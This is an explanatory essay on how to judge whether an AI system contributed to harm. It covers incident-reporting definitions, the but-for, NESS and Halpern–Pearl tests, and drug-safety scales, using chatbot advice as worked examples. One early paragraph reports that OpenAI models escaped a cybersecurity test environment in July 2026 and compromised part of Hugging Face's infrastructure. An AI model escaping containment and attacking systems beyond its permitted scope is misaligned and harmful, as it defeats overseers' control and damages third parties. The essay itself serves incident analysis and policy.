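# Deciding Whether an AI System Contributed to Harm: Methods of Causality Assessment

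## What it means to say an AI system contributed to harm

Causality assessment is the practice of judging whether a suspected cause contributed to a particular harm. Drug-safety reviewers do this when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, accident investigators after a crash, and courts when an injured person sues. Each group has its own test and standard of proof. Regulators, companies and the editors of public databases now face the same task when someone is harmed after using an AI system. The system contributed to the harm if it was one of the causes, even if it was not the only or the main one.

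In most of these cases, a model produces an answer, a person reads it, decides something and acts, and harm follows. The whole sequence is a chain, and each step, such as the step from answer to decision, is a link. Suppose a man with chest pain asks a chatbot whether he needs to go to hospital, and the chatbot replies that he has probably strained a muscle. He stays at home, but he is having a heart attack, and he loses a good part of his heart muscle because of the delay. The blocked artery, the man's own judgement and perhaps a brother who told him not to fuss all played a part, and there is usually no record of what he was thinking when he decided to stay at home.

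Sometimes an AI system contributes to harm without a user acting on its answer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the models acted directly, their contribution is hardly in dispute. OpenAI reported the event to European regulators. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be.

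### Four questions inside one

People who ask whether the chatbot was to blame for the man's injury are usually asking several things at once.

General causation is whether a kind of exposure can cause a kind of harm, such as whether wrong reassurance from a chatbot can lead people to put off treatment they need. Evidence on this comes from groups, such as a trial in which some people get reassuring answers and others get none. Specific causation is whether the exposure caused the harm in a particular case. The man may have decided to stay at home before he typed a word, or he may never have read the reply. His chat log and his messages to his brother are evidence on that, and a trial on other people settles it only in part. If the reply did harm him, then such replies can do harm, but proof that such replies can do harm leaves open whether this one harmed him.

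Fault is also a separate question. A developer who tested carefully and warned its users may still have produced the reply that kept him at home, and a reckless developer may have produced one that he ignored. Fault doesn't decide who should pay, either. No-fault schemes for vaccine injuries compensate people even when nobody did anything wrong, and contracts and insurance often require payment from someone who had no part in the event. An investigator who confuses these questions tends either to clear a system because its developer behaved well or to find that it contributed because the injured person deserves help.

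### The roles an output can play

Suppose the man was about to leave for the hospital when the reply changed his mind. In that case, the reply started the chain of events that led to harm. If he was already inclined to wait and the reply made him surer, it strengthened that inclination. If he had decided to treat himself and asked only how many of the pills in his cupboard to take, a wrong dose in the reply supplied the means of harm. If he mentioned a numb left arm while asking about painkillers and the reply covered only painkillers, the system failed to prevent a harm that was coming anyway.

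The roles matter because each calls for a different comparison. If an output started the chain of events, the natural comparison is with no output: without the reply, he would have gone to hospital. That comparison doesn't work for a failure to prevent harm. The man with the numb arm would have stayed at home without the chatbot too, so the system seems to have made no difference. But he might have gone to hospital if the reply had plainly told him to call an ambulance. Comparing the actual reply with this better one assumes that the system ought to have given the better one, which has to be justified separately. If the system provided the means, its contribution depends on whether the person would have found the same dose elsewhere, such as in a search result. If it strengthened something already under way, there is often no yes-or-no answer, because the reply may have lengthened a delay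 from one hour to six.

The same sentence on the screen can play any of these roles, depending on the man's state of mind before he read it, and the log seldom records that.

### How much proof, and for what

Suppose the evidence puts the chance that the reply contributed at 20 percent. A drug-safety reviewer would want an equally doubtful case on file, because reviewers pool reports from many patients to look for a pattern. Keeping a weak case has little downside, whereas a danger they miss will reach everyone who later takes the drug. An accident investigator, who wants to prevent a repeat, normally calls a factor "contributing" only if the accident would probably not have happened without it, and 20 percent falls short of that. But the investigator can name every factor that meets this test, need not blame anyone, and can recommend fixing something that probably played no part in this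 accident. A civil court would normally dismiss the claim, because the claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not.

Such thresholds can be derived from the losses that each kind of error causes. Let *p* be the probability that the system contributed, *M* the loss from missing a real contribution, and *F* the loss from asserting a false one. Asserting a contribution has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, and staying silent has an expected loss of *pM*. Asserting it therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is nineteen times *F*, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. If *M* and *F* are equal, it is 50 percent, which is roughly the threshold in civil courts, where making an innocent defendant pay is about as bad as sending a deserving claimant away with nothing.

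Nobody can set the threshold for an AI case without knowing what the judgement is for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes the policy goal among the seven dimensions of its framework for incident reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise advises that thresholds for adverse event reporting should follow from the policy's goals.

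Article 73 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will oblige providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists both an early warning system and clear accountability for providers among the aims of this duty. By the arithmetic above, these aims call for different thresholds. Early warning works best with a low threshold, since an unneeded report wastes only a little time, but accountability needs a higher one, since a false finding blames someone wrongly.

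### How AI incident rules word the link

Nearly every definition of an AI incident turns on a causal word, and few come with any means of deciding whether the word applies.

The most widely copied wording comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its report *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Under the report's clarifications, psychological harm counts, as does harm from uses outside the system's intended purpose, including deliberate misuse. An event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident is a hazard. The clarifications don't explain how to tell an indirect contribution from a coincidence.

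The AI Act uses the same phrase in its definition of a serious incident. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses "results in", "resulting from" and "causing", and New York has adopted California's definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these texts and lists the unsolved problems with definitions: whether to include near misses, how to validate a definition, and how to count one failure that recurs. The list omits how to judge the causal link, although every text the paper compares on realised harm depends on that judgement.

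The European Commission's draft is the exception because it contains a test. A problem with the system counts as a cause if the harm, in the form it took, would not have occurred without that problem. This is known as the but-for test. A parenthetical loosens this to cases where the harm would be "reasonably likely" or "more probable" not to have occurred. Those are two standards, because something can be reasonably likely at 30 percent but is more probable than not only above 50. Article 73 itself requires a provider to report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood" of one. For the largest general-purpose models, which fall under a separate regime, the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the trigger for reporting a death as "reasonable suspicion of causality". There are thus three phrases for what may be the same degree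 of doubt.

On indirect links the European Commission is fairly generous. It offers four examples:

- a system misreads a medical image, and a physician then makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient;
- a credit score wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses the loan;
- a system classes a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find;
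- recruitment software discards qualified candidates because of gender or ethnicity, and the employer looks only at those who remain.

A human decision or omission in the middle of the chain therefore does not break the link. But the reader of these examples already knows that the physician erred *because of* the misreading, and that the doctor *would* have found the condition. A provider with a real case knows neither. The examples show which kinds of causal chain count, but they don't help a provider find out whether one occurred in a given case.

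The Commission's draft would count only cases in which people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, leaving out incidents due to "unexpected errors" by users. The physician in the first example makes an error by accepting a wrong reading, so the example fits this limit only if that error was to be expected. The limit mainly concerns which contributions a provider must answer for, which lawyers treat separately as proximate cause, rather than whether the system contributed. Although the OECD and the Commission use the same phrase, harm from an unforeseeable misuse is an incident for the OECD, while the provider need not report it under the Commission's draft.

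None of this is settled law. The European Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. That date has passed, and the guidance still appears to be a draft. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists it under *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, on a page that also records a postponement. Amendments to the Act have moved the reporting duty to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

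### Forms, databases and a rule that skips the question

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's reporting form, which has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. In one mandatory field, submitters must state how the AI system relates to the incident by choosing one or more of these options: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance and intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. A direct cause is "the primary reason for the incident", while a contributing factor played "a supportive or secondary role".

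The OECD form ranks an AI system's contribution by importance but gives no rule for the ranking. A submitter can mark the same system as both the primary reason and a secondary one. The form's categories also don't match the European Commission's. On the form, a system that fails to detect what it was expected to detect has a direct link to the incident, but one of the Commission's examples of an indirect link is a patient wrongly classed as low risk, whose doctor then misses the illness. Anyone can fill in the form, from the developer to the injured person, and the field for steps to reproduce the incident, which would help someone check the claim later, is optional.

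The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), the draft template that accompanies the guidance, has no such menu. Providers describe the "likely causality" in free text and, in the final report, add their evaluation of possible root causes. A provider that concludes the event was not reportable explains why. Filing is expressly not an admission that the system "caused or contributed to" the incident. The provider is therefore the first to judge whether its system contributed. It has the most to lose from finding that it did, but also the best access to the evidence. Article 73 forbids the provider to alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of causes until it has told the authorities, and the Commission's draft counts changes to log files among such alterations.

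The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, can include an incident without establishing that an AI system caused the harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated" and state that the database does not adjudicate every factual claim. An earlier definition, which Sidhu and colleagues trace to 2021, covered systems that had caused or very nearly caused harm.

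By 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), 214 incidents in the database had labels from a harm taxonomy developed at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Annotators decide whether tangible harm occurred without considering whether an AI was involved, and decide separately whether an AI system was involved. If they answer yes to both, the system and the harm were part of the same event, but one may not have led to the other. Another taxonomy in the database, which covers technical failures, comes closer to a graded verdict because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, each label is marked "known" or "potential". But those marks apply to the reasons the system failed, and a system can fail for a known reason without causing harm.

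"Implicated" is an accurate word for a collection of allegations, but the distinction between being implicated and causing harm tends to be lost when others reuse the records. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines 9,001 incidents from three public sources, including this database, and describes them as cases in which AI systems "directly or indirectly caused harm". The researchers screened reports from the OECD's news monitor for whether an AI system had contributed, which left 6,129 incidents. The other 2,872 came from two databases whose editors had already selected them, and the editors of at least one had asked only whether a system was implicated. Language models coded the incidents, and the main model agreed closely with a human coder on 100 of them (kappa = 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But that figure covers labels such as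 the type of risk and who suffered the harm, which assume that the AI system contributed.

American road-safety regulators took a different approach. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, was in use at impact or within the 30 seconds before it. A company must report the crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or the vehicle struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes that led to a tow-away or certain property damage. These terms come from an amendment that NHTSA issued in April 2025 and that took effect that June.

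A company filing such a report does not have to judge what caused the crash. If a drunk driver hits a car from behind while it waits at a red light with its automation on, the crash goes into the data. A crash 40 seconds after the driver switched the system off stays out, even if an hour of automated driving had dulled the driver's attention. The rule therefore includes some crashes that the automation did not contribute to and misses some that it did. But two companies with the same facts will file the same report, whereas they might fill in a form with a box for "contributing factor" differently. Whoever analyses the data then has to assess causation, and can compare many cases to do so.

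The rule for car crashes would be hard to apply to chatbots. A crash is sudden and visible, and the car records what was switched on. Someone may act on a chatbot's advice within a minute or after months of conversation, so any time window would be arbitrary, and the provider often never learns that harm occurred.

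## The but-for test and the cases it gets wrong

The but-for test counts something as a cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Courts start with this test, and the European Commission's draft guidance adopts it. To apply it, an investigator has to describe a hypothetical situation in which something else replaces the suspected cause. For an AI system, there are at least four possible replacements, and the test can give different answers depending on which one the investigator chooses.

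### One injury, four comparisons

A woman asks a chatbot how to get mould off her bathroom tiles. It recommends adding vinegar to bleach, which gives off chlorine gas. She does this with the door shut, and the gas damages her lungs.

Suppose an investigator then learns four things. The last time the user had mould, she scrubbed it with bleach alone. A rival chatbot, given the same question ten times, recommends the mixture three times and warns against it seven times. The developer had built a filter that adds a warning to replies about dangerous mixtures, but had not switched it on. The first web search result is a forum post with the same recipe.

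| What replaces the reply | What she would probably have done | Did the reply make the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot and no other advice | Scrubbed with bleach alone | Yes |
| The rival chatbot's reply | Mixed the two in about three cases out of ten | Probably (about 70 percent) |
| The same reply with the filter's warning | Left out the vinegar, if she read the warning | Yes, if she read it |
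| The forum post | Mixed the two | No |

The chatbot is absent in both the first and last rows, which differ only in what she does next. A comparison with "no chatbot" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where she would have turned instead.

Halpern (2015) states the test formally in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and there is some other value *x*′ of *X* under which the outcome would not have occurred. The result depends largely on which alternative values are considered. If the possible replies include a stern warning that would have prevented the outcome, the actual reply is a but-for cause. If they include only "recipe" and "no reply", and without a reply the user would have gone to the forum with the same outcome, it isn't.

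The decision at hand should determine the list. A developer deciding whether to switch on the filter needs the third row, as does a provider applying the Commission's draft, whose test removes only the *problem* and leaves the system in place. Similarly, for negligence, *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001), an article on American injury law, compares the defendant's conduct with the same conduct changed just enough to be non-negligent. A clinic choosing between two chatbots needs the second row. A government considering a ban needs the first and last rows, weighted by how many people would do each.

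### Two sources, one source too early, and a missing warning

Even with a well-chosen comparison, the but-for test fails when each of two causes would have been enough alone. Suppose the woman reads both the chatbot's reply and the forum post before she starts, and either alone would have persuaded her. Removing just one would not have changed her decision, so by the but-for test neither contributed, although she got the idea only from them.

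This is overdetermination, a problem American courts have long faced. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed. Wright also discusses a harder case, *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), in which twenty-six mill owners each let a little sewage into a creek, and the combined stench ruined the land downstream. No single discharge was enough to do the damage, and removing any one would probably have changed nothing. The court held that all the owners had caused it. A person may be in the landowner's position if a chatbot, a video and several friends all nudge them towards the same mistake.

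Removing both sources at once does change the outcome. But Wright points out that anything can count as a cause under this method if it is added to a set whose removal already prevents the harm. Removing the reply, the post and the colour of her towels would also leave her unhurt, so the colour of her towels would count as a cause.

In pre-emption, only one of the sources takes effect. The woman reads the chatbot's reply and mixes the cleaners, while the forum post is open in the next tab, where she would have read it a minute later. The reply again fails the but-for test, which is plainly the wrong result, because nothing else persuaded her. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, gives the example of a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee shoots, and his bullet clearly causes the death, although the victim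 would have died either way.

Wright objects that repairing the but-for test by describing the harm in more detail assumes the conclusion. "The injury she suffered at 10:14 from the chatbot's recipe" would not have happened without the chatbot, but only because the description already includes the chatbot's recipe as the source of the injury. By the same method, a man's pink suspenders contribute to his "death while wearing pink suspenders". Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, add that a pedestrian near a shooting exerts a slight gravitational pull on the bullet, so a full enough description of the death makes the pedestrian a cause of it.

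The third awkward case is omission, such as the missing warning that the filter would have added. The but-for question is whether a warning would have changed what she did. Suppose she copied the recipe from the first line and read no further. A warning at the end would not have prevented her injury, because she wouldn't have seen it, and reading to the end would not have prevented it either, because there was no warning. But she would have been fine if there had been a warning and she had read it. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), one of several such cases that Wright collects, a car-hire company had failed to repair the brakes and the driver never applied them before hitting a pedestrian. The court held that the company's failure was not a cause.

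Omissions also leave an investigator with more to guess. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on suits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert police about the alleged shooter; OpenAI denies the claims. Even if the plaintiffs prove this, a but-for finding also requires that the police would have acted on the alert and that their action would have stopped the attack.

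All these failures occur because the test checks only whether removing one factor changes the outcome, and a second source or a second omission can keep the outcome in place. The test errs only by missing causes, so a well-founded positive result stands, but a negative result does not rule a factor out. Wright trusts the test to include causes but not to exclude them, and Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under the more elaborate definition below.

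### Wright's repair: a necessary element of a sufficient set

Wright, building on the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, tests whether a condition was necessary within a set of conditions instead of within the whole situation. Under his NESS test, a condition contributed to a harm if and only if some set of conditions that actually existed was sufficient for the harm and would not have been sufficient without that condition. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), an earlier paper by Halpern, states this formally. *A* is a cause of *B* if there is a set *S* = {*A*₁, …, *A*ₖ} of events that all occurred, with *A* = *A*₁, such that *S* is sufficient for *B* and *S* − {*A*₁} is not.

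For the woman who read both sources, one such set contains the reply, her trust in it, the two bottles in the cupboard and the closed door. Together these are sufficient for the injury, but without the reply they aren't, because nothing else in the set would make her reach for the vinegar. The forum post isn't in this set, so it doesn't affect whether the reply was necessary to it. A parallel set contains the post instead of the reply, so both contributed. The test also correctly counts each mill as a cause. If it took twenty discharges to spoil the land, each mill was necessary for a set of itself and nineteen others to be sufficient.

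In the pre-emption case, any sufficient set that includes the post must also include her acting on it. She never did, so only the reply contributed.

Wright had more trouble with omissions. He concedes that his first account of the unused brakes could seemingly be reversed to give the opposite verdict. His later answer relies on an order of dependence. Working brakes matter only if someone presses the pedal, so if no one does, the defect has no effect. Likewise, a missing warning has no effect on someone who wouldn't have read it. Where there is no such order, both omissions count as causes, as when two people each fail to turn off a switch and only turning off both would have prevented a fire. Wright makes an exception for people who don't try a safeguard because they know it is missing or defective. A user who has learned to skip a chatbot's boilerplate warnings comes close to that exception,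 so the fact that she never read to the end may not show that a missing warning had no effect.

The first of Fumerton and Kress's three objections is that sufficiency presupposes a deterministic world. They imagine a bomb that radioactive decay sets off at random. Planting it wasn't sufficient for the explosion, yet the planter obviously caused it. The same problem arises with chatbots, because a model's output is usually partly random and no law of nature makes a reader follow advice. The but-for test gives the right answer for the single random bomb, but both it and the sufficiency test fail if there is a second bomb timed to go off a little later. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Beckers extended formal definitions of actual causation to nondeterministic models in 2025.

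Second, the test counts too many things as causes. If a railway switchman fails to prevent a collision, the fact that Bill Gates was not watching over him is also a necessary element of a sufficient set. Fumerton and Kress find this tolerable, because the law has other ways to narrow the list.

Fumerton and Kress's third objection concerns a ship stopped by a collapsed bridge when a second bridge further up the river has also collapsed. Together with the laws of nature, the second collapse guarantees that the ship won't reach port, so it seems to pass the test even though the ship never reached the second bridge. Wright answers that sufficiency must be *causal*, meaning that every step from cause to effect actually took place. Fumerton and Kress reply that this comes close to defining causation as causation. The objection is philosophically serious, but an investigator who already knows how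 bleach and web browsers work can still use the test to sort known mechanisms in a particular case.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl make those mechanisms explicit. They published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. It starts from a model *M*, which lists variables and gives equations for how each depends on the others, and a context *u*, which fixes the background facts. (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context. [*X* ← *x*′] means setting *X* to *x*′ by hand and leaving the other equations unchanged.

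In the 2015 version, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of the outcome φ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** Both actually happened: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *X* = *x* and (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2.** There are a set of variables *W*, whose actual values are *w*, and an alternative value *x*′, such that changing *X* to *x*′ while holding *W* at *w* removes the outcome: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*]¬φ.
- **AC3.** *X* is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

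If *W* is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. *X* can stand for several variables at once, so AC3 excludes irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the towels.

In the two earlier versions, an analyst could also set *W* to values it never had, so AC2 needed a second part to rule out false causes. This part requires the outcome φ to occur when *X* is restored to *x*, *W* is set to the hypothetical values *w*, and every subset *Z*′ of the remaining variables is held at its actual values *z*: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W* ← *w*, *Z*′ ← *z*]φ. The 2005 revision also required this for every subset of *W*.

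For the woman who read both sources, let *R* = 1 if she reads the reply, *P* = 1 if she reads the post, and *H* = 1 if the gas injures her. Reading either is enough to injure her, so *H* = *R* ∨ *P*. Here *R* = *P* = 1. Setting *R* to 0 leaves *H* at 1, even with *P* held at its actual value, so *R* = 1 alone fails AC2. Setting both to 0 gives *H* = 0, and setting only one to 0 does not, so the pair satisfies all three conditions. The pair is the cause, and each source is *part* of a cause. The earlier versions allow setting *P* to 0, after which *R* decides the outcome, so each source is a cause by itself. These verdicts differ mostly in wording. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his version, and being part of a cause is enough for contribution.

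In the pre-emption case, let *P* = 1 mean that the post is in the next tab, and let *D* = 1 mean that she acts on it. She does so only if the post is there and the reply is not, so *D* = *P* ∧ ¬*R* and *H* = *R* ∨ *D*. In the actual case, *D* = 0. If we hold *D* at 0 and set *R* to 0, the injury disappears, so the reply is a cause. Removing the post does not prevent the injury, whatever else we hold fixed, so the post is neither a cause nor part of one.

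### Who draws the model, and what counts as normal

Without the variable *D*, the pre-emption case has the same equation as the overdetermined case, and the post counts as part of the cause. Adding one variable therefore changes the verdict, and a party to a dispute can exploit that.

Halpern uses a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to start to show that adding a variable to a model can change which event counts as a cause. The same is true of the woman who read both sources. If her lawyer adds a variable for "the post persuaded her without the reply", the reply becomes the only cause. If the developer's expert instead adds "the reply persuaded her without the post", the post becomes the only cause. Both models give the same prediction for every combination of sources, so an experiment that only varied what she read could not distinguish them. Halpern considers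 this an advantage, since the variables express which mechanism the modeller cares about. In a contested case it is a weakness, unless the parties accept only variables whose values can be established from evidence such as a browser history.

The result also depends on what counts as normal. In Halpern's example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. Under the earlier versions, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival, and under the 2015 version it is part of a cause. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock deal with such cases by counting an imagined situation only if it is at least as normal as the real one. The same rule resolves the example of Bill Gates at the railway switch.

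But "normal" can mean usual or proper, and the two meanings can give different answers about a missing warning. If most chatbots leave out the warning about bleach, a reply that includes it is unusual, so under the first meaning the omission no longer counts as a cause. Under the second it still does, provided that chatbots ought to give such warnings. If "normal" means usual, then, a bad practice shared across an industry could mean that no firm in it counts as contributing to the harm. Choosing the second meaning requires a judgment about what developers owe their users, so a question that was supposed to be factual comes to depend on fault.

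The definitions also disagree about refusals. Suppose the chatbot declines to answer, and the woman turns to the forum and follows the post. Under NESS, the refusal contributed because it helped send her to the forum, and the forum's recipe led to the injury. Beckers calls this kind of result unacceptable. His own definition keeps NESS but adds that there must be some alternative to the factor that would not have led to the harm by the same route or part of it. If the chatbot's only alternative was to give the recipe, the refusal did not contribute, because the recipe would have harmed her directly and Beckers counts the direct route as part of every longer one. The refusal does count as contributing if "a clear warning" is added to the replies the chatbot could have given, because a warning might have kept her safe.

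None of these authors can settle such disagreements by proof. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right, only that it is useful. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition violate a constraint drawn from the everyday understanding of preemption and overdetermination, and that theories of actual causation should be empirical.

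The choice of causal model matters less when a record supplies most of the model. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply the 2015 definition to teams of AI agents and robots that send one another signed commands, each citing the messages it acts on. Their system handles pre-emption by first discarding commands whose effects never reached the outcome. If a supervisor should have sent a halt order but didn't, the system represents that order as a separate variable. They prove that the results match NESS in all the kinds of incident they test. However, the system can fully clear an agent only if all influence between the agents passes through the recorded channel. A chatbot's log would miss outside influences, such as a forum post the user read in another tab.

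### "They would have found it elsewhere"

A developer can answer the woman's complaint by arguing that she would have found the recipe on the forum anyway. This defence relies on the fourth row of the table, and it bears more on whether the AI system added risk than on whether it contributed to the harm.

If 1,000 people follow the chatbot's recipe and are injured, but 900 of them would otherwise have found and followed it elsewhere, the chatbot added 100 injuries. Anyone deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot or make it refuse such questions needs that figure, because neither step would prevent the other 900 injuries. The figure is much less useful for deciding whether to include a warning, which would reach all 1,000 people before they looked elsewhere. If 800 of them would heed it, a warning would have prevented 800 injuries, eight times as many as the chatbot added.

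As for contribution, all 1,000 people read the reply and did what it recommended, and the forum played no part. Wright discusses a traveller in the desert. One enemy poisons his water keg, a second empties it without knowing about the poison, and the traveller dies of thirst. He would have died anyway, but the second enemy caused his death and the poisoner did not. For Wright, the fact that a harm would have happened anyway can limit what a defendant must pay, but only if that is almost certain and the other source is not itself liable. It doesn't show that the defendant was not a cause. If it did, the forum's owner could also deny contributing by pointing to the chatbot, and each source would count as contributing to less harm as more sources offered a dangerous recipe.

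The factual premise also needs more support than it usually gets. The woman would have had to search, find the recipe rather than a warning against it, believe it, and act on it in the same closed room. The existence of a page with the recipe is evidence for only part of the second step. If the four steps have probabilities of 90, 70, 80 and 80 percent, each given the ones before, the chance of all four is about 40 percent.

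One form of the argument does bear on whether the reply contributed, namely that she had already found the information elsewhere. If her browser history shows that she read the forum post the day before and bought the vinegar that evening, the reply may have played no part in her decision. The investigator can look for a record of this because it is a claim about what happened, not about what she would have done.

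## The Naranjo scale and the WHO-UMC categories

A woman starts a new medicine on Monday and has a rash by Thursday. The medicine may have caused it, but so may a virus, another medicine or the illness it was treating, and the rash looks much the same in each case. Doctors usually choose between diagnoses by running tests, but Lane, Hutchinson and colleagues (1986) point out in *A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment* that there are no good tests for whether a drug caused a problem.

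A drug-safety reviewer who receives the report still faces a but-for question. Lane and colleagues count a drug as the cause if the event would not have happened "as and when it did" without it. The reviewer seldom knows enough about the patient's body to build a causal model, so she looks for clues. Two of them come close to showing what would have happened without the drug. Dechallenge means stopping the drug to see whether the harm recedes, and rechallenge means giving it again to see whether the harm returns. Both compare the same patient with and without the drug, though at different times. Both also require a harm that can recede, so neither is possible after a death.

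Reviewers long relied on an overall impression of such clues to call a drug a "definite", "probable", "possible" or "doubtful" cause, and they often disagreed. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) replaced that impression with ten questions whose scores are added up.

### Scoring a case on the Naranjo scale

The questions now circulate as a one-page form, the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*. An ordinary case from Lane and colleagues shows how they work. A 17-month-old boy who goes to day care catches a cold. On the third day his temperature reaches 39.4 °C, and his paediatrician finds an infection in both ears and prescribes the antibiotic amoxicillin. Within 24 hours he has three watery bowel movements. The diarrhoea lasts through the ten-day course, stops within two days after the course ends and does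 not come back.

| Question | Yes | No | The boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive earlier reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes: +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Not tried: 0 |
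| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | Yes: −1 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried: 0 |
| 7. Did blood or another fluid contain a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | Not measured: 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Same dose throughout: 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | Not recorded: 0 |
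| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | None recorded: 0 |

"Don't know" scores 0 on every question, and totals run from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one. The boy's total is 3, so amoxicillin is a possible cause of his diarrhoea.

That verdict depends heavily on question 5. "Yes" is a fair answer, because the original infection could have upset his stomach, or he could have caught a stomach bug at day care. A rater who thinks both explanations far-fetched will answer "no", which raises the total from 3 to 6 and makes amoxicillin a probable cause. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) object in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* that the wording makes it hard to answer "no", since something else *could*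 nearly always have caused the event.

The boy's case scores a point on Question 3 because his diarrhoea stopped after he stopped taking amoxicillin. That point overstates the evidence against the drug, because a stomach bug would probably have cleared up by then too.

A "definite" verdict is hard to reach because doctors rarely give a patient a drug again just to see whether it does harm, and few patients receive a placebo or have their drug levels measured. Without points from questions 4, 6 and 7, a case needs full marks on the other seven questions to reach 9, the minimum for "definite".

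### The WHO-UMC categories

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden works with the World Health Organization's international drug-monitoring programme. It developed a method that has no points. A rater reads the whole case, weighs it and picks a category, a procedure that specialists call global introspection. Four of the six categories form a ladder:

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | Dechallenge | Rechallenge |
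|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease or other drugs cannot explain the event | Plausible response | Satisfactory, if necessary |
| Probable/likely | Reasonable | Unlikely | Clinically reasonable response | Not required |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear | Not required |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausible | No condition | No condition |

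"Certain" also requires a distinctive event, meaning a specific medical disorder or a recognised effect of the drug. The remaining two categories are for cases that lack information. Reviewers use "conditional/unclassified" temporarily while they seek more data, and "unassessable/unclassifiable" for reports that nobody can judge.

The boy's case is again "possible", because the timing is reasonable but an infection could also explain the diarrhoea. If a stool test had found no infection and none of the other children had been ill, other explanations would be unlikely and the case would move to "probable". It would probably never reach "certain", even if a second course brought the diarrhoea back, because ordinary diarrhoea has too many causes. If the diarrhoea had begun minutes after the first spoonful, while half his day-care group was ill, the case would drop to "unlikely". In less extreme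 cases, "possible" and "unlikely" are hard to tell apart. A stomach bug that could explain the diarrhoea is usually also a plausible explanation, so the rater has to decide on timing alone.

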